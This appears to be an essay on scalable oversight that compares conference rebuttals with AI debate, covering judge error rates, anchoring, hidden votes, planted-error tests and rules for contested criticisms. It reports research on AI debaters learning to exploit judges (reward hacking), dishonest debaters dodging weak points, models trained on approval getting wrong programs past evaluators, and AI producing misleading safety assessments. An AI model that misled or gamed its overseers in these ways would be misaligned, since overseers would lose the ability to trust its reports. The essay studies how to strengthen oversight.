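But how often people are right depends on which questions we count. They may be right 98% of the time on the questions they normally face and far less often on the ones that trained debaters choose. Authors also choose, on a smaller scale, which criticisms to contest.

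Wei Dai asked, in a comment on Irving's post, how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving suggested giving teams of experts more time on some of the questions. Another option was to raise ε until the system stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection against judges' errors the developers could add while keeping the system useful, but it wouldn't measure how often the judges were wrong.

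Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive anyone. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and which humans judge with systematic errors. In the online version, they add that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten studies rely on the same dataset, a judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

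*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying systems after developers have built them, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. A safety case used this way for debate would require measuring judges' errors repeatedly. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on predicted human approval of its arguments, f rose from 41% to 65%, so an estimate made before training would have been 24 percentage points too low afterwards.

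### Who plays which part in a rebuttal

| Part in a debate | At a conference | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Authors | They usually believe their claim and can improve the paper |
| Opposing advocate | Nobody, though reviewers do some of the work | Reviewers know less than the authors and have little to gain by winning |
| Judge | Reviewer, then area chair | The reviewer judges a reply to their own criticism |
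| Other judges | Co-reviewers | They see one another's scores before the final verdict |

Rebuttals and ordinary use of AI are both closer to consultancy than to debate, because neither has an opposing advocate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

A conference reviewer acts as both critic and judge, roles that debate gives to different participants. A critic should press an objection as far as the evidence allows, while a judge should drop it as soon as someone refutes it. Area chairs are closer to debate judges because they read both sides and usually have no score to defend. But area chairs at NeurIPS write a summary before the authors reply, so they may have already begun to form an opinion. The replacement area chairs at ICLR 2026 were closer to debate judges, since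 they took over papers they hadn't handled before.

Rebuttals can also differ from debate protocols in who chooses the disputed point. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic chooses which subclaim to examine. In a rebuttal, the authors can choose which criticisms to answer, which is more like a prover choosing to dispute the estimate that looks most wrong. But a prover who disputes a correct estimate can lose points when someone checks the claim, while authors who contest a sound criticism usually lose nothing if the reviewer concedes and very little otherwise.

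Authors also get only a few verdicts a year to learn from, whereas an AI advocate in training might get thousands. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats learning to exploit the judge as the default result of debate training unless the debaters are restricted. Word limits of up to 150 prevented this in its experiments, but such limits can also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

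### Record a judgement before the advocate speaks

If researchers record a judge's initial answer, they can tell whether later arguments corrected a mistake or caused one. Rahman and colleagues did this when the consultant contested the judge's initial answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If the judge is still changing their mind after each new statement at the end, the debate hasn't settled anything.

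The drawback is that the judge may become attached to the first answer. The human anchoring trial found no sign of this but couldn't rule out a moderate effect. Gemma 3 changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier one.

Judging a question for themselves first doesn't protect people from a misleading advocate either. In *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's, then researched the question online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

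Recording first judgements therefore seems more useful for measuring persuasion than for preventing it. An overseer could record them in a random half of cases and compare the final verdicts in the two halves, which would also reveal any anchoring.

### Hide the other judges' votes

The case for hiding votes is strong, because medical researchers moved their own scores towards invented ones that came with no reasons. Carro and colleagues found that requiring a consensus in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time when the panel needed a consensus and 25.1% when it didn't.

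Discussion can also help. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after deliberating. The overseer could collect votes first, then share the judges' arguments but not their votes, and have them vote again, so that a judge who has found a decisive error can still warn the others.

### Bring in a judge with no earlier position

A new judge can accept a correction without admitting a mistake. Carro and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much an earlier position can matter. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4, as judges, to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. The debate slightly reinforced what each group already believed, although the models may partly have been following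 their instructions.

The evidence from people is less clear. Those who started with low confidence gained about four percentage points more from debate than confident people did, but chance could explain the difference.

A new judge also has to learn the case, and may lack the knowledge that made the first judge critical, as area chairs often do. As a compromise, another reviewer of the same paper could decide each disputed criticism, which would take less work because they have already read the paper. That reviewer would still have an opinion of the paper, but wouldn't have to rule on their own objection.

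### Require an answer to every criticism

If advocates may skip criticisms, they can hide the one that matters most. Barnes and Christiano ran into a similar problem when dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and the weak parts of their arguments. To solve it, they had each side list claims and objections, then select one for the next round.

A rule that only required an answer to every criticism would let a critic bury an honest advocate in trivial objections, and the judge would have to read all the replies. An AI could also comply by contesting every criticism and still win on many points where it was wrong. Irving and colleagues deliberately depart from competitive debating, which penalises speakers for leaving arguments unanswered, because one decisive flaw should be enough to settle a debate.

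A better rule might require the advocate to concede or contest each criticism in a sentence, then let the critic choose one contested point for close examination. The rebuttal for the tumour-scan paper would then have had to state whether the same patients appeared in both datasets, and the reviewer could have let that point decide the score.

### Spend the judge's time on checkable claims

Judges do best when they can verify something, as with the quotations in the hidden-story experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate gives an example from software. Two debaters start by arguing about a large change to a program and end up disagreeing about which version of a library is in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

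*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI advocates work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions.

But a claim the judge can check may not be the one that matters. In the study by Wen and colleagues, for example, wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests. If judges reward claims they can verify quickly, an advocate will offer many such claims, so the critic should help choose what the judge checks.

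Judges can't settle every dispute with a simple check. ICLR authors defended themselves most often on theory and novelty. A judge can verify that an earlier paper contains the same equation, but it is harder to judge whether a new use of that equation is an important idea.

### Test judges with planted errors

An overseer could measure h and f for human judges by planting known errors, as it could for AI reviewers. Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to learn about human error, in subjects such as mathematics where someone can check the verdicts.

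The number of trials depends on how good the judges need to be. If f is around 0.2, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 false claims

To support a claim that f is below 1%, with 95% confidence, judges would have to reject about 300 false claims in a row.

Even then, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. A judge who always notices a wrong number may miss a misleading comparison, and a judge who knows that a test is under way may read more carefully than usual. The results also become outdated as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

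Tests can also help an overseer decide which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level of confidence, so the overseer would need another way to decide the rest.

### Objections to the comparison

Paper quality has no agreed true value, so two reviewers can disagree without either having made a mistake. This seriously weakens any conclusion that rebuttals make acceptance decisions better or worse. It matters much less for criticisms that someone can check, such as "the comparison is missing". Rebuttals are still relevant to AI oversight, because Bowkis and colleagues expect oversight to be hardest on fuzzy questions. In that respect, a conference may be a better model of oversight than a quiz about a story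 hidden from the judge.

Most authors are also honest, so trusting them may be sensible. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of true rebuttals and 50% of false ones. If p is the share of contested criticisms that are mistaken, an accepted rebuttal is right with probability

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

This is 94% when p is 0.9 and 64% when p is 0.5. A reviewer who looks reliable when most authors are truthful would look careless if fewer of them were. A high rate of acceptance is therefore weak evidence of gullibility, and reviewers might be more careful with an AI they had reason to distrust.

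Judges might not be careful enough, though. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, even though the judges knew the consultants might be lying. Even with an honest advocate, people don't always know when to defer. In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of questions correctly, while people who could consult it answered 69% correctly.

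Reviewers are unpaid, and many judge several papers in the same week, but this objection mostly affects findings about silence and inattention. Paid judges would probably open more rebuttals, so conference data may underestimate how often a professional overseer would accept a valid correction. Pay and time are less certain to reduce f, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong programs after the model's training, though they tried no less hard.

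Finally, authors can repair their papers, whereas Alice would lose the holiday debate if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. Irving and colleagues tested the effect of holding a liar to one answer in a game where two AI players argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels to an AI judge. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't.

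When authors add an experiment, they change what the reviewer is judging. Rising ICLR scores are therefore weaker evidence of persuasion, because the papers themselves may have improved. The trials with invented scores don't have this problem, since nobody changed the proposals. Conferences could remove much of the ambiguity by asking reviewers for two final scores, one for the paper as submitted and one for the revised version.
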